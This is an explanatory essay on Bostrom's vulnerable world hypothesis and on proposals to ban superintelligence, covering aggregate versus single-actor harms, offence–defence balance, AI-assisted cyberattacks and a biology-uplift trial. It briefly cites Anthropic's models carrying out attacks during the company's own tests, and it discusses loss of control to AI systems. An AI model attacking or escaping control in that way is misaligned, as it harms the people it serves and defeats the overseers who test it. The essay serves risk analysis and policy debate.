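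In the scenario Bostrom calls "easy nukes", governments might try to confiscate the ingredients for nuclear weapons after a few cities had been destroyed. In his optimistic version, the world has no electricity or window glass, people have abandoned the cities, informers watch their neighbours, and the police may shoot anyone caught with forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, people fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society is too broken to make any more. The pandemic recipe is a biological version of this scenario.

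### What the hypothesis says

According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they first move far enough away from what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features:

1. Governments have a limited ability to prevent crime. They cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing even things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
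2. There is no dependable way of getting governments to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People have very different motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of the population, that is more than double the combined death toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza. He sets the threshold below extinction because he thinks people would accept drastic measures to prevent much smaller disasters.

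He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. His purpose is to work out what would follow if it were true.

### Four ways to be vulnerable

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people cause a disaster by accident | A physics experiment starts a process that turns the whole Earth into "strange matter" |
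| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nukes |
| 2a | A few powerful actors can cause devastation and have a reason to do it | A country can safely destroy its rival's nuclear weapons by striking first |
| 2b | A great many people each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |

Whether a technology belongs to Type 1 depends on how easy it is to use and how much harm each use does. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years if they could, with the same effort, make a germ that killed billions after a single release.

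Ordinary motives are enough to cause a Type 2 catastrophe. During the Cold War, neither superpower could expect to find and sink all the other's missile submarines, so neither could strike first and escape retaliation. A technology for tracking submarines would have removed that protection, and each side might then have attacked out of fear that the other was about to. In Type 2b, the motive can be quite weak. Bostrom suggests that a saving of less than 1% of income might tempt half the world's population to do something that would ruin civilisation if that many people did it.

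The history of nuclear weapons includes a case similar to Type 0. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists on the American project, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield 6 megatons. They had assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute. Both did, so the yield was 15 megatons, and fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom considers it lucky that the scientists made their mistake in calculating the yield of Castle Bravo and not in calculating whether the atmosphere would ignite.

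### Why Bostrom looks beyond bans

Bostrom first considers prohibition as a remedy. He rejects it as a general answer because giving up technological development altogether would mean stopping people everywhere from inventing things, which is hardly realistic. He also thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe, since it would destroy most of humanity's potential.

He does support giving up particular lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which could let a country make bomb material in a smaller plant that uses less energy. That risk outweighs the benefit of slightly cheaper nuclear power. More broadly, he recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks. For similar reasons, many biologists now want to rule out creating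 mirror life, bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. But people can only hold back a technology this way if they have some idea how dangerous it is before they develop it, and delay is a lasting solution only if somebody eventually finds a defence.

The other partial measures have gaps too. Restricting materials works for uranium but not for common materials such as glass, and the threat of prison won't deter people who are willing to die. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people might cut the danger from Type 1 technologies by only 5 or 10%. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people or a billion, and nobody can say in advance which is more likely. If it is closer to a billion, halving the number of attackers would still leave far too many.

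One of the two remaining general remedies is policing good enough to stop almost anyone from carrying out a catastrophic attack. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around their neck. AI software analyzes the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. At $140 a year per person, covering the whole world would cost roughly a trillion dollars a year, less than 1% of world GDP. Bostrom thinks it might even save money, because governments would need fewer courts and prisons.

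The other remedy is global governance strong enough to make every country comply. This is the main protection against Type 2a, since surveillance at home does not stop a government from attacking its neighbours and might even make war easier to organise. Type 1 may need both remedies. If one person with a germ could kill billions, a country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger everyone, even if it refused because its constitution protects privacy. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates.

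Bostrom acknowledges that the loss of freedom could be severe. Dictators could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to persecute people with unpopular beliefs. People who knew they were always on record might stop saying anything interesting. If a bad ideology captured a world government, political progress might end, because no other country would be left as an example of a better life. Bostrom does not judge whether the protection would be worth these risks.

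He does warn against waiting, because surveillance on this scale would take many years to build, while a blogger might explain how to misuse a new discovery within days of its publication. He suggests that governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. In the meantime, he recommends narrower steps, such as requiring background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it.

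### Is there a black ball?

Robin Hanson, an economist who writes the blog Overcoming Bias, replied in a post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He wrote that he had never seen a data series showing that technology is making it easier for small groups to do great damage, whether with guns, germs, hacking or anything else, though many people believe it is. He quoted Kevin Kelly, who wrote in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than one could 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, had also looked for a strong upward trend in the damage done by small actors and found none.

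This is good evidence against a steady increase in danger, but the hypothesis requires only a single invention that is dangerous enough. Records of earlier bombs gave little warning of Hiroshima. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, one of the most senior American officers of the Second World War and a former teacher of physics and chemistry at the naval academy, said the atomic bomb would never go off.

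Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, also describes an imaginary planet whose sands are grains of magnesium with a thin protective coating. Its air is carbon dioxide, which puts out most fires, so its inhabitants have never seen fire. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide, which releases more oxygen. Anyone who made a little oxygen and a strong enough spark could set the sands alight across the planet. This would seem absurd to the inhabitants until they had learned a lot of chemistry, and then it would be easy to do.

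Nielsen makes a similar point against the argument that an easy disaster, if possible, would already have happened by accident. Chance produces only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas someone who understands the science can look for the dangerous ones. So a vulnerable world could look safe for a long time. This doesn't establish that our world is vulnerable, and Nielsen doesn't claim that it is. He sets out a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which it is extremely unlikely that any technology would make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing. He sees a range of positions between this hypothesis and the view that the world is vulnerable.

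Taking the hypothesis seriously has made Nielsen doubt that scientists should pursue basic research openly and aggressively forever. He wants any replacement for that approach to keep most of the benefits of a liberal society, and he would like safety to be profitable, perhaps through a tax on companies whose AI does harm. He also notes that early talk about the dangers of AI seems to have inspired several founders of the leading AI companies. A campaign to ban another technology could likewise inspire people to develop it. Szilard faced a similar problem, since he could not explain his worry without giving away the secret.

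Hanson's other objection is harder to answer. Lawyers say that extreme cases make bad law, and he thinks the same may be true of extreme scenarios. He argues that planners who consider unlikely disasters that stronger government would prevent should look just as hard for those it would cause. Bostrom said little about the drawbacks because he thought they were already well known. Hanson replied that there might be new drawbacks, which nobody will find by looking only for new benefits.

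The most obvious risk is a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez on a system of cameras in every home that the police may switch on only with a warrant. It might run properly for years, but it would be hard to dismantle and very useful to a repressive government. Bostrom answers that designers could require several independent bodies to agree before anyone used the system, and that a careful version built in calm times might prevent a cruder one built in panic after an attack. Even if the risk of tyranny did rise, he thinks it might be worth accepting.

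That last answer depends on two probabilities that nobody knows. Governments have misused surveillance many times, while easy nukes remain a thought experiment. Bostrom's own definition of existential catastrophe includes permanently blighting humanity's future, so a permanent world dictatorship would also qualify. Since either choice could lead to an irreparable loss, it makes sense to prefer bans that need little surveillance, which usually means stopping a technology while it still depends on something rare.

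### Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

Campaigners want to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at every kind of mental work. The scarce input in this case is the advanced chip, which Hendrycks and his co-authors would also use as a chokepoint.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Steve Bannon, who advised President Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised President Obama (Miotti, 2026, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). Because the statement sets conditions for lifting the ban, it is closer to a call for a moratorium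 than for a permanent prohibition, though they may never be met. In Britain, the Labour peer Lord Hunt has called for an international moratorium on similar grounds, in a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* and in the article *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*.

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published a draft treaty setting out what such a halt would involve, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute concedes that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, but makes an exception for superintelligence. It thinks humanity could probably survive other AI disasters, such as a large cyberattack, but not the loss of control to a system more capable than people. An AI system's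 behaviour comes from hundreds of billions of numbers that an automated process adjusts, rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will do in a new situation.

The institute cites surveys in which many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and notes that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that these estimates are guesses, but a government that rejects them still has to decide what to do without an estimate.

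The treaty would limit the total number of arithmetic operations anyone may use to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

These limits are so strict that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, had already taken about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones on that scale. The institute set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and guessing too high could be disastrous.

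To check compliance, governments would first find existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence and whistleblower tips. They would then track new chips from the few factories that can make them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would check whether the owners were running old models or training new ones. At a realistic speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 16 such chips would take about two years to reach the upper limit, so someone with a small hidden stock could cheat only slowly.

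The treaty also restricts research, because better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same number of operations. If research continued freely, a legal training run might eventually produce what the treaty is meant to prevent. The institute would ban work that leads towards superintelligence or would make cheating harder to detect, and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. The research ban is the weakest part of the plan, because a new algorithm is an idea, and governments would have much the same trouble suppressing it as Szilard would have had with easy nukes. They would have more time, though, as long as using the idea still required a lot of chips.

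Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that weapons-type controls are not enough. In his view, set out in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Persuasion magazine, June 2026), a nuclear weapon is a tool that people decide whether to use, while a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives. If he is right, keeping such a system away from terrorists would not make it safe, even in the hands of a responsible government. He also rejects AI companies' proposals to slow down, because people would still end up with a system they could not control.

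Miotti wants a coalition of strong countries to ban superintelligence at home and use their control of the chip supply, backed by "credible deterrence", to stop anyone else from building it. He does not want to stop AI in general or set up a global regulator. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, he urges governments not to wait for another warning shot. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute took a similar line in *Statement* (2026), after world leaders discussed the AI race at the UN that September. He welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions.

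### The British and American bills

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists it as a ten-minute rule motion, a procedure that lets an ordinary MP make a short speech asking permission to bring in a bill. ControlAI's draft of the bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage British security by defeating or getting around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

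Nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition, so the bill also covers "precursors". Large suppliers of computing power would have to record who uses it. Companies would have to take precautions against making their models much better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, or developing dangerous technologies such as weapons. Letting AI do a substantial part of AI research with little human direction would be a crime. People who intentionally or recklessly worked towards superintelligence could go to prison for life, and companies could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The bill would also require the government to seek an international ban.

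More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government was considering narrower measures against threats to national security, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. The bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate, on 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave it little chance of becoming law, because bills of this kind rarely do without government support.

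In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. Their press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the bill as "forthcoming". The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules. Offenders could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", according to Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With 'Corporate Death Penalty'*.

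The American definition is much broader than the British one. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can match human mental performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some products already on sale may fit that definition. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, and its president said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people (Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)). A permanent ban on such systems would be very different from the one Miotti describes, which does not restrict ordinary AI.

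### The case against a ban

A ban that only some countries obeyed might leave the technology to the others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute agrees, and in 2025 estimated that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped together but did nothing about the rest of the world, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The British bill has the same problem on a small scale, because it would not apply to work done wholly abroad and a company could avoid it by moving.

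Supporters therefore want the United States and China to lead, and to put pressure on other countries through trade benefits, sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of forbidden projects. The plan does not depend on trust between the two governments, because each could check on the other. But disrupting a project in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war. The attacks on Iran, which ended the inspections there, are a discouraging precedent. The draft treaty acknowledges that the political will for an agreement did not exist when the institute wrote it.

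A ban would also give up the good that more capable AI might do. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti in the same magazine, argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. Someone might use AI to design a deadly virus, but scientists might use it to design a vaccine against every such virus, and a ban could prevent both. The article argues instead for government standards, testing and approval, like those used for earlier technologies such as aircraft.

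The vaccine would be an enormous benefit, but it is not clear that it requires a system nobody can control. If existing AI or a modest improvement on it would be enough, a narrow ban would sacrifice little. The draft treaty is broader and would stop companies from training even new models no larger than many they already had. Its supporters accept that it would give up valuable abilities, and they have to argue that years of delay in medicine and science are justified. These losses are easier to defend under a moratorium than under a permanent ban, which would continue even if scientists learned to make superintelligence safe.

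A ban would also give some people a lot of power. The United States and China would at first be the only members of the council that ran the treaty, and countries outside it might resent this, as many resent the privileges of the five recognised nuclear powers. Under the British bill, the Home Secretary could order a company to stop an activity for six months, and renew the order, even if the company had broken no law.

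The institute admits that its treaty creates some opportunities for authoritarian rule, but thinks the current race creates more, since whoever built a superintelligence and managed to control it would have few rivals left. ControlAI's draft deals with part of this problem by binding the British government as well as private companies, so ministers could not ban superintelligence for everyone else and build it themselves. An international ban would have to bind the American and Chinese governments in the same way, and both would have to let inspectors into their most secret laboratories.

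## Harms that add up and harms that one actor can cause

Supporters of review and response tend to think of cases like car exhaust, while supporters of bans think of cases like the pandemic recipe. Much of their disagreement is about whether a technology's total harm depends on what most of its users do or on what the worst one does.

### When harm is a sum

Suppose a million cars each emit one unit of pollution a year. A new standard requires a 90% cut, but a tenth of owners cheat by removing the pollution controls. The 900,000 cars that comply now emit 90,000 units and the other 100,000 cars emit 100,000, so total pollution still falls by 81%, from a million units to 190,000.

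An official can also estimate fairly well what a million cars emit by measuring the exhaust of a thousand of them picked at random, and can measure again a year later to check whether the emissions standard is working.

Most people who cause diffuse harm have ordinary motives, so ordinary incentives work on them. In Bostrom's example, half the world does something ruinous to save less than 1% of income. He doubts that persuasion would help much. Making people twice as altruistic, so that it took a saving of 2% to tempt them, would prevent disaster only if the saving were between 1% and 2%. But a tax slightly larger than the saving would remove the temptation for everyone who had to pay it.

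Standards are easiest to enforce when officials can inspect a few manufacturers instead of millions of users. Liability works when a court can trace the harm to someone who can pay damages, such as the owner of a factory that has poisoned a river. It works badly for smog, because nobody can show whose exhaust made a particular child ill.

Harm does not always rise in proportion to use. Bostrom imagines a climate in which greenhouse gases build up for years with little visible effect, and then temperatures rise sharply. Halving emissions might prevent the whole disaster or only delay it. Some diffuse harms also cross borders, so even a government that could perfectly enforce any environmental rule at home would need other governments to adopt the same rule.

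### When one actor is enough

Now suppose that a million people have the pandemic recipe and everything they need to use it, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a pandemic in a given year. The chance that nobody does is the chance that the first person doesn't, multiplied by the chance that the second doesn't, and so on. If *N* people each have a yearly probability *p*, then

chance of at least one attack in a year = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

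| People able to attack | Chance of at least one attack in a year | Expected attacks in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 10 |
| 500,000 | 99.3% | 5 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 |

If the authorities stop half of these people, an attack is still almost certain. If they stop 90%, the same level of compliance that removed 81% of the pollution, the chance of an attack is 63% a year. If they stop 99%, the chance is 9.5% a year, or 63% over a decade.

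Averages don't help much here. If researchers interviewed a thousand of the million people, there would be a 99% chance that none of them would attack that year.

Partial control reduces the expected number of attacks in proportion to its effectiveness. If each attack destroyed one city, going from ten attacks a year to five would spare five cities a year. It would also double the average wait for the first attack, from about five weeks to about ten. But if a single attack could kill most of humanity, those extra five weeks would be almost the only benefit.

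Control works much better when few people are capable of an attack. Going from 10,000 capable people to 5,000 nearly halves the yearly chance of an attack, from 9.5% to 4.9%. This is one reason to act early. Bostrom suggests that for the first few years only specialists in certain laboratories might be able to use a dangerous new biological technique, so screening job applicants there could noticeably reduce the risk.

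The formula assumes we know how much damage one attacker can do, but we don't know this for a future technology. Bostrom's estimate that halving the number of would-be attackers might cut the danger by only 5 or 10% allows for this uncertainty. Suppose the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation lies in a range of three to six tenfold steps, such as one to a thousand or one to a million, and is equally likely to fall in each step. Halving the would-be attackers lowers their number by about three tenths of a step, which is about 10% of a three-step range and 5% of a six-step range.

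The probability of 1 in 100,000 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real one. The calculation also assumes that people act independently and that *p* stays the same. Dangerous people may instead belong to one group that acts together or not at all, which would make a first attack less likely than the table shows. After a first attack, *p* might rise because others copied it, or fall because governments reacted. Controls also differ in whom they stop. A good background check might catch most of the dangerous people, while a ban that only honest people obeyed would hardly reduce the risk.

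Liability does little to deter someone planning to start a pandemic, who could never pay for the damage and may not expect to survive. Courts could hold the attacker's suppliers liable, which would give them a reason to vet their customers. But the threat of damages stops working once they exceed what a company is worth, and a pandemic's damages would exceed what any company could pay. The United States has a similar problem with nuclear power stations. It makes their operators buy insurance and caps what they owe after an accident, but relies on licences and inspectors to keep the plants safe.

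### Whether defence keeps up

In the formula, cutting everyone's chance of success to a tenth does roughly as much good as stopping nine tenths of the people. Defences can lower the chance of success and reduce the damage from attacks that succeed. How much they help depends on the offence–defence balance, meaning whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about AI misuse, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, rests on this balance.

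The balance between attack and defense can change simply because both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that in several kinds of conflict extra spending first helps attackers and later helps defenders. A wall along half a border is of little use because an invader can go around it, so extending it along the whole border far more than doubles its value. France had not extended the fortifications of the Maginot Line along its Belgian border, and the German army exploited this gap in 1940.

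They apply the same idea to software. Suppose a program has *V* flaws. Attackers find *a* of them and defenders find *d*, each searching at random, and attackers can use only the flaws that defenders have missed. On average,

usable flaws = *a* × (*V* − *d*) / *V*

For a program with ten flaws, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
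| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

If attackers and defenders get better tools at the same rate, the program becomes less safe until each side finds half the flaws, and safer after that. Defenders do better still if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which might happen if they use the same AI tools.

Defenders win in the end only if they can cover every point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets this condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and large numbers of them would get in each other's way. If each missile faces one interceptor that works nine times out of ten, an average of one missile gets through when ten are fired and ten get through when a hundred are fired, so the attacker keeps gaining as both sides spend more.

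These models are simple, and the software model assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find and that programmers add no new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogen attacks for later research.

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts predictions that new technology will upset the balance between offence and defence. One piece of evidence in that debate is a graph of death rates in war, which shows no clear long-run trend. O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, replies that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. This seems right, because deaths also depend on how often people choose to attack. Nuclear weapons made it far easier to destroy a city, yet nobody has used one in war since 1945.

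### Cyberattacks in 2026

Cyberattacks are the best recent evidence of what happens when attackers get much better tools. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that the NCSC said none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Many attackers were combining cheap open-weight models with programs that security professionals had designed to test their clients' defences.

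These programs mostly look for easy targets, such as systems with default or leaked passwords, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The NCSC's annual report, covered in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, attributes 88% of incidents at large organisations to four familiar routes: flaws in public-facing software, fraudulent messages, misuse of genuine accounts, and remote-access services.

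Attackers have been so successful that some cannot keep up. TechRadar's *‘We are too busy currently’*, citing a Reuters report, describes an American company that contacted its attackers to give in to their demands. The attackers replied that they were too busy and asked the company to wait.

The November findings support the case for resilience, since organisations could prevent many of these attacks with measures they already know about. They also reveal a weakness in Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, in which every flaw found is also fixed. Many organisations have left known flaws unfixed for years, so better tools for finding flaws will not protect them unless they also get better at fixing them.

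The finding that AI brought attackers nothing new may not hold for long. In December, the UK government's AI Security Institute published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke in without human help in every completed run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But it said the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

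Defenders can use the same abilities. In the autumn, researchers using AI discovered two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of the world's websites rely on, and governments and companies worked urgently on fixes, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. But TechRadar suggests that rushed updates caused some of the recent failures in banking and American air traffic control.

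Most of the damage from cyberattacks is the sum of many separate losses. The NCSC puts the cost to British organisations at almost $20 billion a year, and blocking half the attacks would probably save a good part of that. But a single attack can do great harm if its target serves enough people. If an attack on Poland's electricity grid in December 2025 had succeeded, half a million people could have lost power.

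### Engineered pathogens

Biological attackers may have a more lasting advantage than software attackers. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines within hours, even if some owners are slow to install it. Vaccines take much longer. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, but regulators didn't approve the first thoroughly tested vaccines until that December, and a year later billions of people still hadn't had one. An attacker also needs only one pathogen that existing vaccines don't stop, while defenders would have to prepare for a very large number of possible pathogens.

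In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, vaccines alone may never cover every point of attack. Cleaner indoor air, better masks and early detection might do more, because they work against many pathogens at once. Bostrom points out that if nobody can develop an adequate defence against a technology, the world stays permanently vulnerable to it. It is too early to say whether this is true of engineered pathogens.

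For now, much of the protection comes from how hard it is to make a pathogen. Someone who has to complete five steps, with an even chance of failing at each, succeeds on average once in 32 attempts. AI could weaken this protection by helping beginners with each step.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Nobody gave the participants instructions, and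 the AI models had their safety filters switched off.

Four people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, succeeding 69% of the time against 55%. They also tended to get further in the tasks even when they didn't finish. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

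The trial is good evidence that AI did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in the summer of 2025, but weaker evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made people 1.3 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.35 times.

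That range matters a lot for a proliferation-type risk. The 10,000 people in the table have a 9.5% yearly chance of at least one attack. If AI changed each person's chance of success by the same factor, that yearly chance would be about 12% on the best estimate, and between 7% and 21% across the range.

The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, so they did not have to set one up or obtain materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. The success rates therefore probably overstate what a beginner could do alone. But someone determined to cause harm might spend much longer than eight weeks, and might be more skilled at using AI than the participants were.

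The trial's biggest limitation is the age of the models. Most participants' work relied on models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks. Developers have since released much more capable models. The British cyber tests show how quickly models can go from failing a task to completing it reliably, although skill at hacking does not establish skill in a laboratory. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects that serious biological risks may soon follow those in cybersecurity, but a trial from 2025 cannot show whether he is right.

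### Risks that fit neither kind

An arms race involves a few governments that already have the dangerous technology, so keeping it from everyone else does not remove the danger. Each government bases its choices partly on fear of the others. Bostrom imagines that the scientists building the first atomic bomb had found a 1% chance that it would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years of study to settle the question. They would surely have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Governments on good terms, such as those of Finland and Sweden, do not worry about which of them might strike first. With so few governments in an arms race, a change of attitude in one or two of them could remove much of the danger.

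Inspection, standards and liability can all help with accidents at a single developer, because the developer wants to avoid them, officials have only one known organisation to watch, and it usually has money. Liability is limited by what the developer could pay. The risk grows as more organisations take up the same work. If each of 100 laboratories has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disastrous accident each year, the chance of at least one such accident in a year is about 9.5%. Bostrom adds that one developer's caution achieves little if less careful developers soon follow with the same technology.

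AI systems that act on their own do not fit the calculation well because a million copies of one model, unlike a million people, share the same training and therefore many of the same faults. A situation that causes one copy to behave dangerously might have the same effect on many others. Screening users would not prevent this, since it could happen even when every user was honest, as in the attacks that Anthropic's models made during the company's own tests.

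Amodei treats loss of control as a separate risk from cyberattacks and biological weapons. He wants independent experts to test powerful models for all three before companies release them, and he wants the government to be able to block a release. If someone found a fault after release, the developer could correct or withdraw every copy it ran itself, but not downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

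## Whether harm shows itself in time to be undone

A company can withdraw a faulty drug, pesticide or AI model only after somebody notices the fault. Review and response therefore works only if people can see the harm, identify its cause, and reverse it before it becomes intolerable.

A technology can meet some of these conditions and fail others. The sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and by the end of 1961 doctors had linked it to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. They noticed the link fairly quickly because such defects are normally very rare. But the drug had already harmed roughly 10,000 children, and withdrawing it could not reverse their injuries. The painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks, which are common, so a doctor whose patient had one was unlikely to suspect the drug. Its maker withdrew it in 2004, after five years on sale, when a clinical trial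 comparing it with a placebo confirmed the danger.

How much a delay in detecting harm matters depends on how the harm grows. If it increases by the same amount every month, it is 12 times as large after a year as after a month. If it doubles every month, it is about 2,000 times as large. Monitoring that takes a year to detect harm may therefore be good enough for exhaust fumes but useless for a new virus.

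### What it is worth to wait

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained in 1974 why it can be better to put off a decision. In their example, which Sunstein (2008) recounts in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, officials choose whether to keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. They can still allow logging later if they keep the forest, but they cannot reverse a clear-cut. If they expect to learn more about what the forest is worth, keeping it has option value, because they will be able to act on what they learn.

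The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. He showed that planners choose the irreversible option too often when they treat the average outcome as certain and ignore that they will know more later.

Suppose a new technology has a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is safe, it yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. If it is dangerous, releasing it fully causes a permanent loss of 100.

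| Choice | Result if safe | Result if dangerous | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release fully now | 20 | −100 | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8 |
| Wait one period, learn the truth, then release if safe | 10 | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Try it at one tenth scale, learn the truth, then release if safe | 1 + 10 = 11 | −10 | 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.9 |
| Release fully now, and stop any danger after a loss of 50 | 20 | −50 | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 13 |

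Releasing the technology now is worth 8 on average, and waiting is worth 9. Waiting gives up the first period's benefit but ensures that nobody releases a dangerous technology. Its advantage is small and depends on the numbers. If the chance of danger were 5%, immediate release would be worth 14 and waiting only 9.5. The two choices are equally good when the chance of danger is 1 in 11.

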